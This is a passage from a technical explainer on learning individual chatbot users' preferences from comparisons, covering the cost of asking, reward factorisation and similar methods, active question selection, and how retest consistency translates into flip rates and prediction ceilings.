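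Interrupting the user can cost more than the judgement itself. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. At $14 an hour, the 44 seconds a comparison takes are worth 17 cents, and a ten-minute recovery is worth $2.33. A question below a chat reply is surely less disruptive than a pop-up during programming, because the user has already stopped to read, but one badly timed question could still cost more than several well-timed ones.

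*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that timing made a large difference to how 15 professional programmers responded to an assistant that offered suggestions unasked. Over five days, the programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at natural breaks, such as after they had saved a finished piece of work. They dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, such as just after they had declined an edit. People would probably be less welcoming to a request for feedback than to these offers of help, because the request has no immediate benefit for them.

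Repeated questions may also lower the quality of the answers. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, reviewed research in which people answer short questionnaires on their phones many times a week. In one study of 706 adults, the time they took to answer fell by 32% over a week. In another, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. Practice explains some of the extra speed, and the researchers stress that not every study finds a decline in quality. But if a chatbot user becomes similarly careless, her flip rate goes up, and each further comparison gives less information than the one before.

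People may put up with the burden for some time before they stop answering. In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden*, people prompted more often felt clearly more burdened but still answered 68% of prompts, compared with 71% in the group prompted less often, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that watches only response rates could therefore miss growing annoyance. Chatbot users can also leave more easily than study participants, who have agreed to be asked. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, one ChatGPT user reports deleting the chat whenever a comparison appears. Neither this single complaint nor the questionnaire studies can show how common this is.

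Some of the burden is avoidable, because systems that can't use a user's earlier answers ask for the same information again. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether an assistant's memory helps it learn when to ask, confirm or act alone. With simulated users, assistants that looked up past exchanges did no better than assistants with no memory.

Asking can also make people less careful. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before giving its recommendation. These participants were more satisfied than the others, but they spent less time reading each reply (55 seconds, compared with 81). The researchers planted an error in two of every three replies, such as a two-week delivery time for a lock that had to be installed within one week. Participants who had answered questions accepted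 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct replies, 76% compared with 61%.

They may have felt that the assistant understood them, but the replies they received also fitted their preferences better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of the better fit. Either effect would be a concern with per-user learning. If our user has told the system that she likes short answers, and it gives her a neat summary of a contract, she may be less likely to notice that the summary leaves out a clause.

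Even so, people say they would rather be asked than profiled. Kirk and colleagues asked their participants to rate six ways of personalising a model on usefulness, comfort and sense of autonomy. Methods that use what people deliberately tell the system averaged 74.2 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences without asking averaged 52.5. Stated preferences and ratings of answers were the most acceptable, and psychological characteristics and physiological responses were the least. Chat history came in between, because people found it useful but thought it reduced their autonomy.

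These participants had just given many ratings for pay, so they may be more tolerant of such requests than most people. Approving of ratings is also different from giving them, as the 0.6% rate at Google shows. I think the survey is better evidence that passive methods may bother users than that users will answer requests for feedback. Implicit feedback takes none of the user's time, but a company that relies on it may lose some of her trust.

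### Computing

The computing cost depends on how much work the system does after each answer. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, describe a system that keeps five written guesses about what a user wants, each with a weight. When she picks an answer, a language model estimates how much each candidate answer would appeal to someone with each guessed preference. A formula like Bradley-Terry turns these estimates into *Pₖ*, the probability of her pick if guess *k* is right, and the system updates the weights:

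$$w_k' = \frac{w_k P_k}{\sum_j w_j P_j}$$

Suppose the system gives equal weight to two guesses about the user, "wants short answers" and "wants long answers". She picks a short answer, which has a probability of 73% under the first guess and 27% under the second. The weight of the first guess rises to 0.73, and a second short pick raises it to 0.88.

Shen and colleagues replayed the recorded choices of 50 people from the PRISM dataset. Using GPT-5, the system cost 2.8 cents per turn and, after 20 turns, predicted the user's choice 61.4% of the time. A version that used other models for some steps cost 1.31 cents per turn and was right 58.8% of the time. A simpler method that kept up to ten bullet points of notes reached 54.4%.

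The GPT-5 version already saves money by ignoring uninformative turns. It skipped 49% of turns, including greetings and cases where one answer was better for reasons unrelated to the user's taste. Without this filter, its cost rose to 4.1 cents per turn and its accuracy fell to 50.5%. When the researchers withheld 80% of the choices, the cheaper version's accuracy fell by only about three percentage points.

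The programmers at Google sent an average of 97 messages each in nine weeks, or about 560 a year. At that rate, a few cents per turn would come to about $16 per user a year for the GPT-5 version and about $7 for the cheaper one. For a million users, that is $16 million or $7 million, which is in the same range as the cost of buying ten comparisons from every user once or several times a year.

Using a stored preference costs much less than updating one in this way. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the personalised model took ten extra tokens (words or parts of words) as input for each user. The written prompts averaged 175 tokens when they contained only demographic facts and 581 when they included a summary of the user's preferences. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 560 questions a year would cost 33 cents with the longer prompt and about half a cent with the ten tokens.

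The difference is a factor of 58, but it comes to only 32 cents a year, too little to determine most companies' choice of method. The ten tokens also require training and access to the model's weights, while a company can add a written prompt to almost any model. Long prompts get expensive mainly when they include large parts of a user's history, or when the model has to process them many times for one request.

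### An account for one user

Suppose a system asks our user for ten comparisons on work questions, one a week. At her 73% consistency, the majority of her choices will match her preference about 93% of the time, if a coin toss settles any tie. Collecting the ten comparisons takes ten weeks, whereas she might take three years to volunteer ten ratings. The account below assumes that each second answer takes her a minute to read, that two of the ten requests come at a bad moment and each take her ten minutes to recover from, and that her time is worth $14 an hour. The totals are illustrative.

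| Cost | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 10 × 1 minute | 10 minutes, or $2.33 |
| Interruption | 2 × 10 minutes | 20 minutes, or $4.67 |
| Regret | 10 × 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Computing | 10 × 2.8 cents | 28 cents |
| Goodwill | No measured price | Unknown |

Her time is worth $7 in total, 25 times the cost of the computing. If the company paid her 50 cents per comparison, the $5 would more than cover her reading time, but not the interruptions as well. Asking her at better times could save more than cheaper computing would, though the interruption figure is the least certain in the table. If she was getting long answers before the comparisons, the regret is no higher than it would have been without them.

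But the system can't identify in advance which users like short answers, as she does, so it has to question other people too. If 30% of users share her taste, it must question 3.3 people on average to find one whose answers it can improve. Together they spend about 100 minutes, and the 2.3 who already had the right answers incur a total regret of 4.7. The person it helps gains 0.2 on every later work question, so offsetting the others' regret takes about 23 such questions, not counting anyone's time.

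## Getting by with fewer answers from each user

Answering ten comparisons can take a user half an hour, counting interruptions, so a system that needs only five can save her a useful amount of time. It can use other people's answers to fill the gaps in hers, and it can ask her only questions whose answers it can't already predict. When researchers have measured both methods, the first has usually reduced the number of answers needed from the user by more.

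### From fifty unknowns to five

Suppose a system describes every answer by 50 measurements, such as its length, its formality and the number of examples in it. A simple model of one user's taste gives each measurement a weight and adds up the results. When she compares answers A and B, only the differences between them matter. If *d*ₖ is the difference in measurement *k* and *v*ₖ is her weight for it, the gap between the two scores is

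$$s_A - s_B = \sum_{k=1}^{50} v_k d_k$$

That leaves 50 unknown weights, all of which the system has to learn from her.

But tastes tend to go together. People who like short answers may also like plain words and few headings. Suppose that five such patterns account for nearly all the ways in which people differ. Then each of her 50 weights is a mix of the five patterns, *v*ₖ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*b*ⱼₖ, where *b*ⱼₖ is the weight that pattern *j* gives to measurement *k*, and *w*ⱼ is how strongly she shows that pattern. Substituting this into the first equation gives

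$$s_A - s_B = \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j \left( \sum_{k=1}^{50} b_{jk} d_k \right)$$

The part in brackets applies a shared reward function to the two answers, and the system can learn that function from other people's comparisons. Only the five numbers *w*ⱼ are specific to her.

How many answers does this save? Fitting weights to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model is a standard problem, logistic regression. With *m* unknown weights and *n* comparisons, the average squared error in the predicted score gap is roughly

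$$\frac{m}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

where *p* is the chance that she picks the answer she prefers. At 73% consistency this is about 5*m*/*n*. To get the typical error down to one point, which is the whole gap between a short and a long answer in the running example, the system needs about 250 comparisons with 50 unknowns and 25 with five. A stricter target raises both numbers but leaves the tenfold ratio alone. (These figures are illustrative, and the formula is only approximate when *n* is small.)

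Twenty-five answers is still a lot to ask of each user. Published methods often need only about ten, partly because they start from a cautious guess about the user's preferences, and partly because choosing between two responses only requires estimating which one the user would prefer, not by how much.

### Reward factorisation, step by step

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method called PReF, which learns the shared functions from data instead of having an expert write them.

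1. The system collects comparisons in which many users judge the same pairs of answers. It arranges them in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair, and enters 1 or 0 depending on which answer the user picked.
2. It approximates the table by the product of two much smaller ones, which hold a few weights for each user and a few scores for each pair. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, gives a rough first version. Without this starting point, results varied a lot from one training run to the next.
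3. It trains a neural network to produce the scores from the text of a prompt and an answer, and adjusts the network and the weights together until the recorded picks are as likely as possible. A penalty keeps the weights small. Otherwise they could double while the scores halved, and the predictions would be exactly the same.
4. For a new user, it freezes the network and fits only her weights, updating them after each comparison.
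5. It uses her weights to choose among candidate answers, or to steer the language model's choice of words as it writes. The language model itself doesn't change.

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested PReF on 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as a liking for concise or informal answers. A language model acting as judge preferred the personalised answers to the ordinary ones 77% of the time after five comparisons from a new user, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Training a separate reward model for each user took about 25 times as much data to reach the same performance.

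They also tried it on 28 real volunteers, who made 30 comparisons each. The system learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's ordinary reply and a version adapted to her. The volunteers picked the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, especially as the shared functions came entirely from simulated users. But the test didn't compare the adapted replies with those of a pooled model trained on the same kind of feedback. Pooled training brought most of the gain in PRISM-X, so the volunteers may have preferred the adapted replies partly because of changes that almost anyone would have liked.

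It is still unclear how many shared functions to use. On the PRISM data, with 40 answers from each user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six. However, PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so they hardly ever judged the same pairs. The researchers used a language model to supply the missing judgements, about 50 for each prompt. Six functions may therefore have been enough because of how the simulated judges varied, and real people may vary in more ways.

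### Where the shared part comes from

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same weighted sum but don't need users to judge the same pairs. They label each comparison with the person who made it and train the shared functions and everyone's weights together. The labels are essential, because when the researchers refitted only the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each new user, it predicted her choices no better than before. A model that learns what people like on average apparently doesn't keep the features on which their preferences differ.

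They tested their method on 500 new simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. With ten answers from a user, the method predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time, and with 30 it adapted well. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten answers in a prompt, did no better than guessing, though both are now old models. The best version of the method had 32 weights per user, which is more unknowns than answers, so the number of unknowns is only a rough guide to how many answers a method needs.

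Barreto and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters when learning the shared functions. More answers from the same raters can't remove the error that comes from having too few raters, and their error bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person. In practice each rater should probably make several comparisons, because a single one can't show which tastes go together. A company with many users could still learn the shared functions well from very few answers per user.

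Another approach is to find similar users instead of shared functions. Collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) builds a network that links each user to the answers she picked and rejected. Two users who never judged the same pair can still be connected through a third who judged some of the same answers as each of them. For a new user, the system needs no further training. It finds existing users who picked some of the same answers and averages their vectors, giving the most weight to those whose predicted tastes best explain the new user's picks.

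The data came from 10,000 simulated users in two or four groups, with each group putting one quality first, such as honesty or helpfulness. With four groups and 16 answers from each new user, the smaller of two versions predicted choices with 61.6% accuracy, against 55.7% for a pooled model. With two groups and eight answers, it gained only about a point (63.9% against 62.8%), but there was little room for more, since even separate models trained on the true groups reached only 64.7%. On pairs about which the two groups disagreed, the pooled model was right 49.9% of the time, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

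*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) uses the background knowledge of a language model instead of other users' answers. Every user fills in the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with three or four possible replies. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire and lists 20 features on which the replies differ, such as humour. A small language model then scores every reply on every feature, and the system learns only how much weight each user gives to each feature.

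The researchers tested this on ten fantasy role-playing characters and eight users who wanted different styles of explanation, with GPT-4o making all the choices. With 64 answers from each character, the method predicted the preferred action 69.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With 50 answers from each of the other users, it predicted the preferred explanation 75.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on the explanations was similar with only 16 answers. But a user has to read four explanations for each answer, or 64 in all, so 16 answers could take her longer than 16 comparisons.

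Borrowing other users' answers doesn't always help much. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 10,402 prompts with eight good answers each, and tests a chatbot that can draw on a database of 10,000 simulated past users. The chatbot found the 20 past users most similar to a new user and put three of their preferred answers into the prompt. This worked only slightly better than using five examples from the new user's own history, even though those five were about unrelated topics. It is also difficult to find similar users from five choices.

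Tests on simulated users can be circular, because the users may be built with the same structure that the method assumes. Each simulated user in PersonalLLM is a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the structure that reward factorisation assumes. Barreto and colleagues built most of their users from 13 properties, and Choi and colleagues built theirs from at most four groups. Such tests show that the methods can find a simple structure when there is one, but they don't show whether real people's preferences are that simple. The most direct evidence here on that question comes from the 28 volunteers.

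### Learning within 24 questions

All these methods need data before the first new user arrives. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes a method that starts with none. In its tutoring benchmark, TutorDuel, 350 simulated students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. For each question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof or a concise cheat sheet, and the student chooses between the resulting answers.

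The CODuel method represents each student by seven numbers. Six measure how much she likes each style in general, and the seventh measures how closely her choices follow a separate model's predictions of which styles suit the question. After each session, the system updates its estimate of how these numbers vary among students, including which tastes go together, and uses it as the starting point for the next student. It also reserves some probability for a student unlike any so far. Each choice the new student makes then shifts its estimate of her numbers towards her own taste.

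Puech and colleagues measure success by regret. Some regret is unavoidable because the system always has to show two different styles, so they count only the rest and report how much of it each method removes compared with picking pairs at random. They tested the methods on three sets of students who played no part in the design.

| Share of avoidable regret removed | Eight new profiles | Mixed traits | Mixed traits and quirks |
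|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from each student alone | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best seven numbers for each student, chosen with hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

A student's own 24 choices removed a bit over a quarter of the avoidable regret, and earlier students' choices helped to remove another 17 or 18 percentage points. Later students benefited more from the earlier choices. CODuel's avoidable regret was about 15% lower than when learning from each student alone for the first quarter of students to arrive, and almost 30% lower for the last quarter.

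CODuel still achieved only 54% to 57% of what the hindsight version (a per-user oracle) did, though the oracle has the unfair advantage of knowing the student's taste from the first question. Showing each student her best fixed pair of styles throughout, also chosen with hindsight, achieved 66% to 76% of the oracle's score. The rest of that score came from changing styles to suit the question, as when the same student wants a proof for one question and numbered steps for another.

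A language model simulated all the students. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons on the students' behalf. The model agreed with one of them 74% of the time and the other 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. These results suggest that the model interprets a written profile reasonably well, but they don't show how real students would choose.

### Choosing the next question

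The other way to get by with fewer answers is to ask better questions. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, use a version of binary search. The system keeps a probability for every possible set of preferences and looks for a pair of answers where it expects the user to pick either one with a probability of about 50%. Whichever the user picks, about half of the possible sets become less likely.

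Possibilities that don't predict the user's pick become less likely but never impossible, because she might have slipped. The system updates the probabilities as HyperTrace does, multiplying each by 1 − γ if the possibility predicts her pick and by γ otherwise. The constant γ serves as the flip rate. Oh and colleagues show that the more usual update, based on the Bradley-Terry formula, can drift towards extreme profiles that give weight to only one quality, even after many answers.

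This example of one round uses made-up numbers. Suppose that, based on earlier users, our user may want short or long answers in plain or technical language, which gives four possibilities. Her flip rate is 27%, as before.

| What she might want | Before | After she picks plain |
|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 20% | 31% |
| Short and technical | 10% | 6% |
| Long and plain | 25% | 38% |
| Long and technical | 45% | 25% |

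The system could show her a short and a long answer that are equally technical. It calculates the probability that she would pick the short one as 0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27, or 41%. Or it could show her a plain and a technical answer of the same length. It calculates the probability that she would pick the plain one as 0.45 × 0.73 + 0.55 × 0.27, or 48%. The system shows her the plain and technical answers because 48% is closer to an even split.

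Information theory gives the same advice. The expected reduction in uncertainty, in bits, is

$$h(q) - h(f), \qquad h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

where *q* is the predicted probability of a pick and *f* is the flip rate. The comparison about language is worth 0.157 bits and the one about length 0.134. Even a perfect split would be worth only 0.159, because at this flip rate most of the variation in her answer is noise.

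She picks the plain answer. The system multiplies the two "plain" rows by 0.73 and the two "technical" rows by 0.27, then rescales all four to add up to 100%. The system hasn't asked about length, but the probability that she wants short answers rises from 30% to 36% because earlier users who liked plain language more often liked short answers too. A question about length is now the more informative one, at 0.147 bits against 0.137, so the system asks it next.

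Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the formula assumes that she is equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, so a system that looks only for an even split may ask about differences she hardly notices. The rule also selects questions to reduce uncertainty, regardless of how much the answer matters to her. She may care far more about length than about language, but the system asks about language first because it is already, wrongly, fairly confident that she wants long answers.

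*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to direct questions. Each task has 15 criteria, such as a conversational tone, and typical users care about only two to four of them. The system, CAPE, asks the user to rate how much she wants a given criterion on a scale from 1 to 5. It uses correlations learned from other users' complete profiles to pick the question whose answer should reveal most about her overall tastes.

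In one example, two simulated users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. One rates a conversational tone 5 and the other rates it 1. CAPE then asks the first about humour and the second about formal definitions, and within five questions it finds all three of each user's preferences. A language model trained by trial and error to ask questions asked both users the same five questions, and found one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

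Across four kinds of task, again with simulated users, using the population's average preferences without asking anything achieved 72% to 82% of the improvement that full knowledge of the user's preferences would bring. Asking five questions raised this to 77% to 87%, a gain of only four to six percentage points. Most of that gain came from the correlations; without them, the system stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. Choosing the questions adaptively required about one-sixth fewer questions than choosing them at random.

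Choosing questions well helped more in other tests. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, the system learned as much from 15 chosen comparisons as from more than 40 random ones. Oh and colleagues' simulated users preferred answers based on chosen comparisons to answers based on random ones 75.7% of the time. One likely reason for the different results is that two random answers may differ in ways that reveal almost nothing about the user's preferences, whereas each of CAPE's random questions is still about a definite criterion.

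Puech and colleagues tried the most ambitious rule, which shows a worse pair of styles now if the student's choice is expected to lower regret later in the session. On the students used for development, it lowered regret by 0.5% compared with always showing the two styles that looked best, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer with limited time should probably get the shared part right before working on which questions to ask.

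### Asking the user to say what she wants

The cheapest option may be to let her write "keep answers to work questions short". This takes a few seconds and needs no second answer to read. If such a statement is right nine times in ten, it is about as reliable as the majority of seven comparisons at 73% consistency. (The figure of nine in ten is illustrative.)

PRISM's participants described in writing how they wanted a model to behave, so Shenfeld and colleagues could compare these descriptions with PReF. Answers that followed the descriptions beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time, while PReF's answers did so 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. A description that takes a minute to write therefore achieved a good part of PReF's gain. The test probably favours PReF, because the language model that scored the answers had also supplied many of the judgements PReF learned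 from. The answers also came from a model with only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make better use of a written description.

One thing it leaves out is whatever the user can't put into words, a difficulty that Oh, Barreto and Thonet and their colleagues all mention. CAPE helps by supplying the words, so that a user doesn't have to come up with "formal definitions" herself. Chatbots that generate their own questions are less reliable. Bose and colleagues cite a test in which 29% of language models' attempts to find out what a user wanted led to answers that suited her worse than a generic one.

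A statement also gives little information about trade-offs. If our user likes both short answers and worked examples, she can truthfully say so, but that doesn't settle whether the system should cut an example to save space. In terms of the weighted sum, she has given the signs of two weights but not their relative size. A single comparison between a short answer without an example and a longer one with it would reveal more about the relative size than another statement would. It therefore makes sense to start from her statements and use comparisons only where her wishes conflict.

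### When a user is unlike the others

Everything the system borrows from other people pulls its estimate towards them. With few answers that usually helps, but it delays learning about someone unusual. If 30% of users like short answers, one short pick is enough for the system to think it more likely than not that a new user does too. If only 5% do, she has to pick the short answer three more times than the long one. At 73% consistency, this takes 6.5 comparisons on average instead of 2.2. (Again, the shares are made up.)

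More answers from a user eventually correct a bad starting guess, but they can't teach the system a preference that the shared functions can't represent. Suppose a user wants short responses about spreadsheets and long ones about contracts, but the shared functions measure length without regard to the type of question. Her choices then cancel out, and the system estimates that she has no preference about length. A hundred more comparisons would only make that estimate more certain. Choi and colleagues' method has a similar limit, because an average of existing users can't be more extreme than all of them.

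An unusual combination of common tastes is much easier to handle than an entirely new taste. With at least 32 shared functions, Barreto and colleagues' method lost almost no accuracy when they made the simulated users as varied as possible. But those users all combined the same 13 likes and dislikes in different ways, so none had an entirely new taste.

The tutoring benchmark shows that borrowing from other students can do harm. On the eight new profiles, two methods that learned only the average taste of earlier students removed 23% of the avoidable regret, while learning about each student separately removed 30%. CODuel guards against this by using other students' data only if it has helped to predict the choices of students who have already finished. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, switching off this check raised avoidable regret to 13% above that of learning about each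 user separately. But the check is based on the average across students, so if borrowing helps most of them, CODuel keeps borrowing even for a student it hurts. Puech and colleagues note that the benefit varied from profile to profile.

Thonet and colleagues report a more hopeful result for Grog, a half-orc barbarian in their role-playing data. Grog prefers direct and aggressive action, and GPT-4o had written few options of that kind. Even the best available actions scored only 2.87 out of 5 for how well they suited him, compared with 3.46 for the average character. After learning his weights, the system generated new actions that scored 3.30. It could do this because it learned from his choices alone and the 20 features described his taste well enough to generalize beyond the options he had seen. This might not work as well for a user whose preferences are unusual in subtler ways.

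### Preferences that change after the questions

Most of these methods also treat preferences as fixed. Oh and colleagues assume that preferences are the same across all tasks. Puech and colleagues assume that they stay constant within a session and offer no guarantee if preferences drift. Bose and colleagues didn't test their method on users whose answers were noisy or changing, and Zollo and colleagues leave changes over time to future work.

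This is reasonable for a session of 24 questions, but it could work poorly over a year. After ten comparisons at 73% consistency, our user has picked the short answer 4.6 more times than the long one on average. If her preference then reverses, a system that weights every answer equally needs about ten more comparisons to get back to where it started.

A system that avoids questions whose answers it thinks it can predict will rarely discover that a user's preferences have changed. Once it is 95% sure that she likes short answers, another comparison about length is expected to give it about 0.03 bits of information, a fifth of what it would give at even odds, so the system asks about other topics instead. CAPE never asks about the same criterion twice in a session.

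## Measuring how consistent a user's answers are

Asking a user the same question twice is the most direct way to find out how much a system should rely on a single answer, though it takes more of her time. The 27% flip rate in the running example is invented. A developer has to measure the real rate, because it affects both how many answers the system needs and how accurate its predictions can become.

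### Running a retest

The developer waits a few days, then shows a user some of the comparisons she has already made. Her retest agreement is the share of these comparisons on which she picks the same answer both times.

The wait before repeating a question should be long enough for the user to forget what she picked. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that checked whether people agreed with themselves. Most of those that gave an interval repeated the questions within one session. Two of the 56 compared intervals, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that people became less consistent as the interval grew. Either fading memory or real changes of mind could explain this, so a few days is a reasonable compromise.

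The second showing of a pair should swap the positions of the two answers. If our user tends to pick the answer on the left when she sees little difference, and the answers stay where they were, she will pick the same one again and look consistent. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost.

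The developer should also hide her earlier choice during a retest, because many people would probably just confirm it. People often accept even a choice they never made. Wu had 50 people compare AI answers and explain their picks. In 200 cases, the page that asked for an explanation showed the rejected answer and told them they had picked it. They noticed only 9% of the time, and some praised the answer they had rejected.

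The user should say whether she finds one answer slightly or much better than the other, so that the developer can tell near ties from clear preferences.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 job. This should catch people who answer many questions at random, but it is too few repeats to measure one person's consistency on comparisons. With 20 repeats and 68% agreement, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 335 repeats. A company could get that many by asking 67 users to repeat five comparisons each, so in practice a retest measures the typical consistency of a group.

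### From retest agreement to a flip rate

The 68% retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from only ten participants. After three days they repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden, and picked the same answer in 51 of them.

To turn this into a flip rate *f*, suppose that errors are independent, so that a slip the first time doesn't make a slip the second time more likely. Suppose also that they are symmetric, so that slips are equally common whichever answer the person prefers. She then agrees with herself either because both choices match her preference or because both are slips:

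$$A = (1-f)^2 + f^2$$

Doubling the agreement *A* and subtracting 1 gives a perfect square, which makes it easy to solve for *f*:

$$2A - 1 = (1-2f)^2, \qquad f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

At 68% agreement, 2*A* − 1 is 0.36 and its square root is 0.6, so the flip rate is 20%. Even a perfect model of a person's preferences would match only about 80% of her individual choices, because it couldn't predict her slips.

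| First choice | Same answer again | Agreement | Implied flip rate | Prediction ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% | 80% |

A model's accuracy is easier to judge against this ceiling. The researchers trained a reward model on some participants' choices, and it correctly predicted 72.8% of other participants' strong preferences. With a ceiling of 85%, that is about two thirds of the way from guessing to the best possible result.

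These estimates are rough. With 75 comparisons, the 95% range for agreement is about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to a flip rate of 12% to 31%, so the running example's 27% is still plausible. The true range is probably wider, because only ten people supplied the answers. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, though it is in the direction the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

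Even if the agreement figure were exact, the ceiling would be uncertain, because the formula assumes the same flip rate for every comparison. Suppose people were perfectly consistent on 36% of the comparisons and chose at random on the other 64%. They would still agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but the best possible model would predict only 68% of their choices. If flip rates vary less sharply than this, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%.

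Accounting for ties could raise the ceiling again. Participants could also say that two answers were about the same, and did so in 148 of the 821 judgements in the main dataset. All 75 retest comparisons started with a definite choice, so a tie on the repeat would seem to count as a disagreement. If, for illustration, 12 of the 24 disagreements were ties, people would have picked the same side in 51 of the 63 remaining cases, or 81%. The flip rate would then be 11% and the ceiling for definite choices 89%, although a model would also have to predict when a person would see no difference.

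Real changes of preference within the three days would also make the flip rate look too high. If a share *d* of preferences had reversed, the relation would become

$$2A - 1 = (1-2d)(1-2f)^2$$

If *d* is 5%, again for illustration, the estimated flip rate falls from 20% to 18%. Lasting reversals within three days are presumably rare, but the questions came from people's own recent chats, and someone may judge travel advice differently once she has booked the trip. Repeated errors have the opposite effect, because a person who remembers her first pick, or is swayed by the same confident tone both times, will look more consistent than she is.

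Other retests give broadly similar results. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label 200 short texts and relabel them two weeks later. People gave the same label 74.2% of the time, although the test was hard because the researchers had chosen texts on which earlier annotators disagreed. The formula applies to two of the four tasks, because those had only two possible labels. Agreement was 74.4% on whether a text was offensive and 80.5% on a grammatical question, which implies flip rates of about 15% and 11%. Individuals' agreement rates ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, and some of that spread is chance, so a group's flip rate may be a fair first guess for a new user.

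Comparisons may be harder to repeat than simple labels. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of models' emotional intelligence, one participant tried to reproduce their judgements of a conversation after several weeks. They matched 80.5% of their binary judgements but only 60.0% of their comparisons. One person and one conversation can't establish a pattern, but 60.0% is close to the 61% agreement that a 27% flip rate would produce.

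### Ratings, rankings and behaviour

Another way to check consistency is to ask about the same thing in different ways. In PRISM-X, ratings and rankings agreed 68.8% of the time, close to the 68.0% from the retest. But the formula for two answers doesn't apply here, because with four models to choose from, two random picks would agree 25% of the time instead of 50%.

Kirk and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which we can convert to a flip rate. Tau is the share of model pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.57, so about 78% of pairs were in the same order, if we ignore ties. Tau equals 2*A* − 1, so the implied flip rate is about 12%. We would expect a lower rate than the retest's 20%, because participants gave both judgements in the same session. They had little time to forget the conversations, and their circumstances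 hardly changed.

Ratings agreed even more often with the price people said they would pay, with the same favourite 72.3% of the time. But these stated preferences matched people's behaviour only about 30% to 39% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance. The behavioural measures were which model a participant wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each model.

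Agreement could be low even if people didn't behave at random. Someone may write more to a model because she enjoys the conversation, or because its answer left out what she needed. Collecting more of the same behaviour wouldn't show which reason applies, so a developer who wants to use implicit feedback should check it against some explicit choices from the same people.

### Where inconsistency comes from

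Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled preference, whereas the flip-rate formula treats every inconsistency as a mistake in expressing a real one. In the original PRISM data, they found 44 cases where the same person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases into four types.

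| Type | What happens | Example of conflicting scores | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | An ordinary reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | The question or scale is faulty, or the person misreads the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 9% |
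| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may not be settled yet | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 2% |

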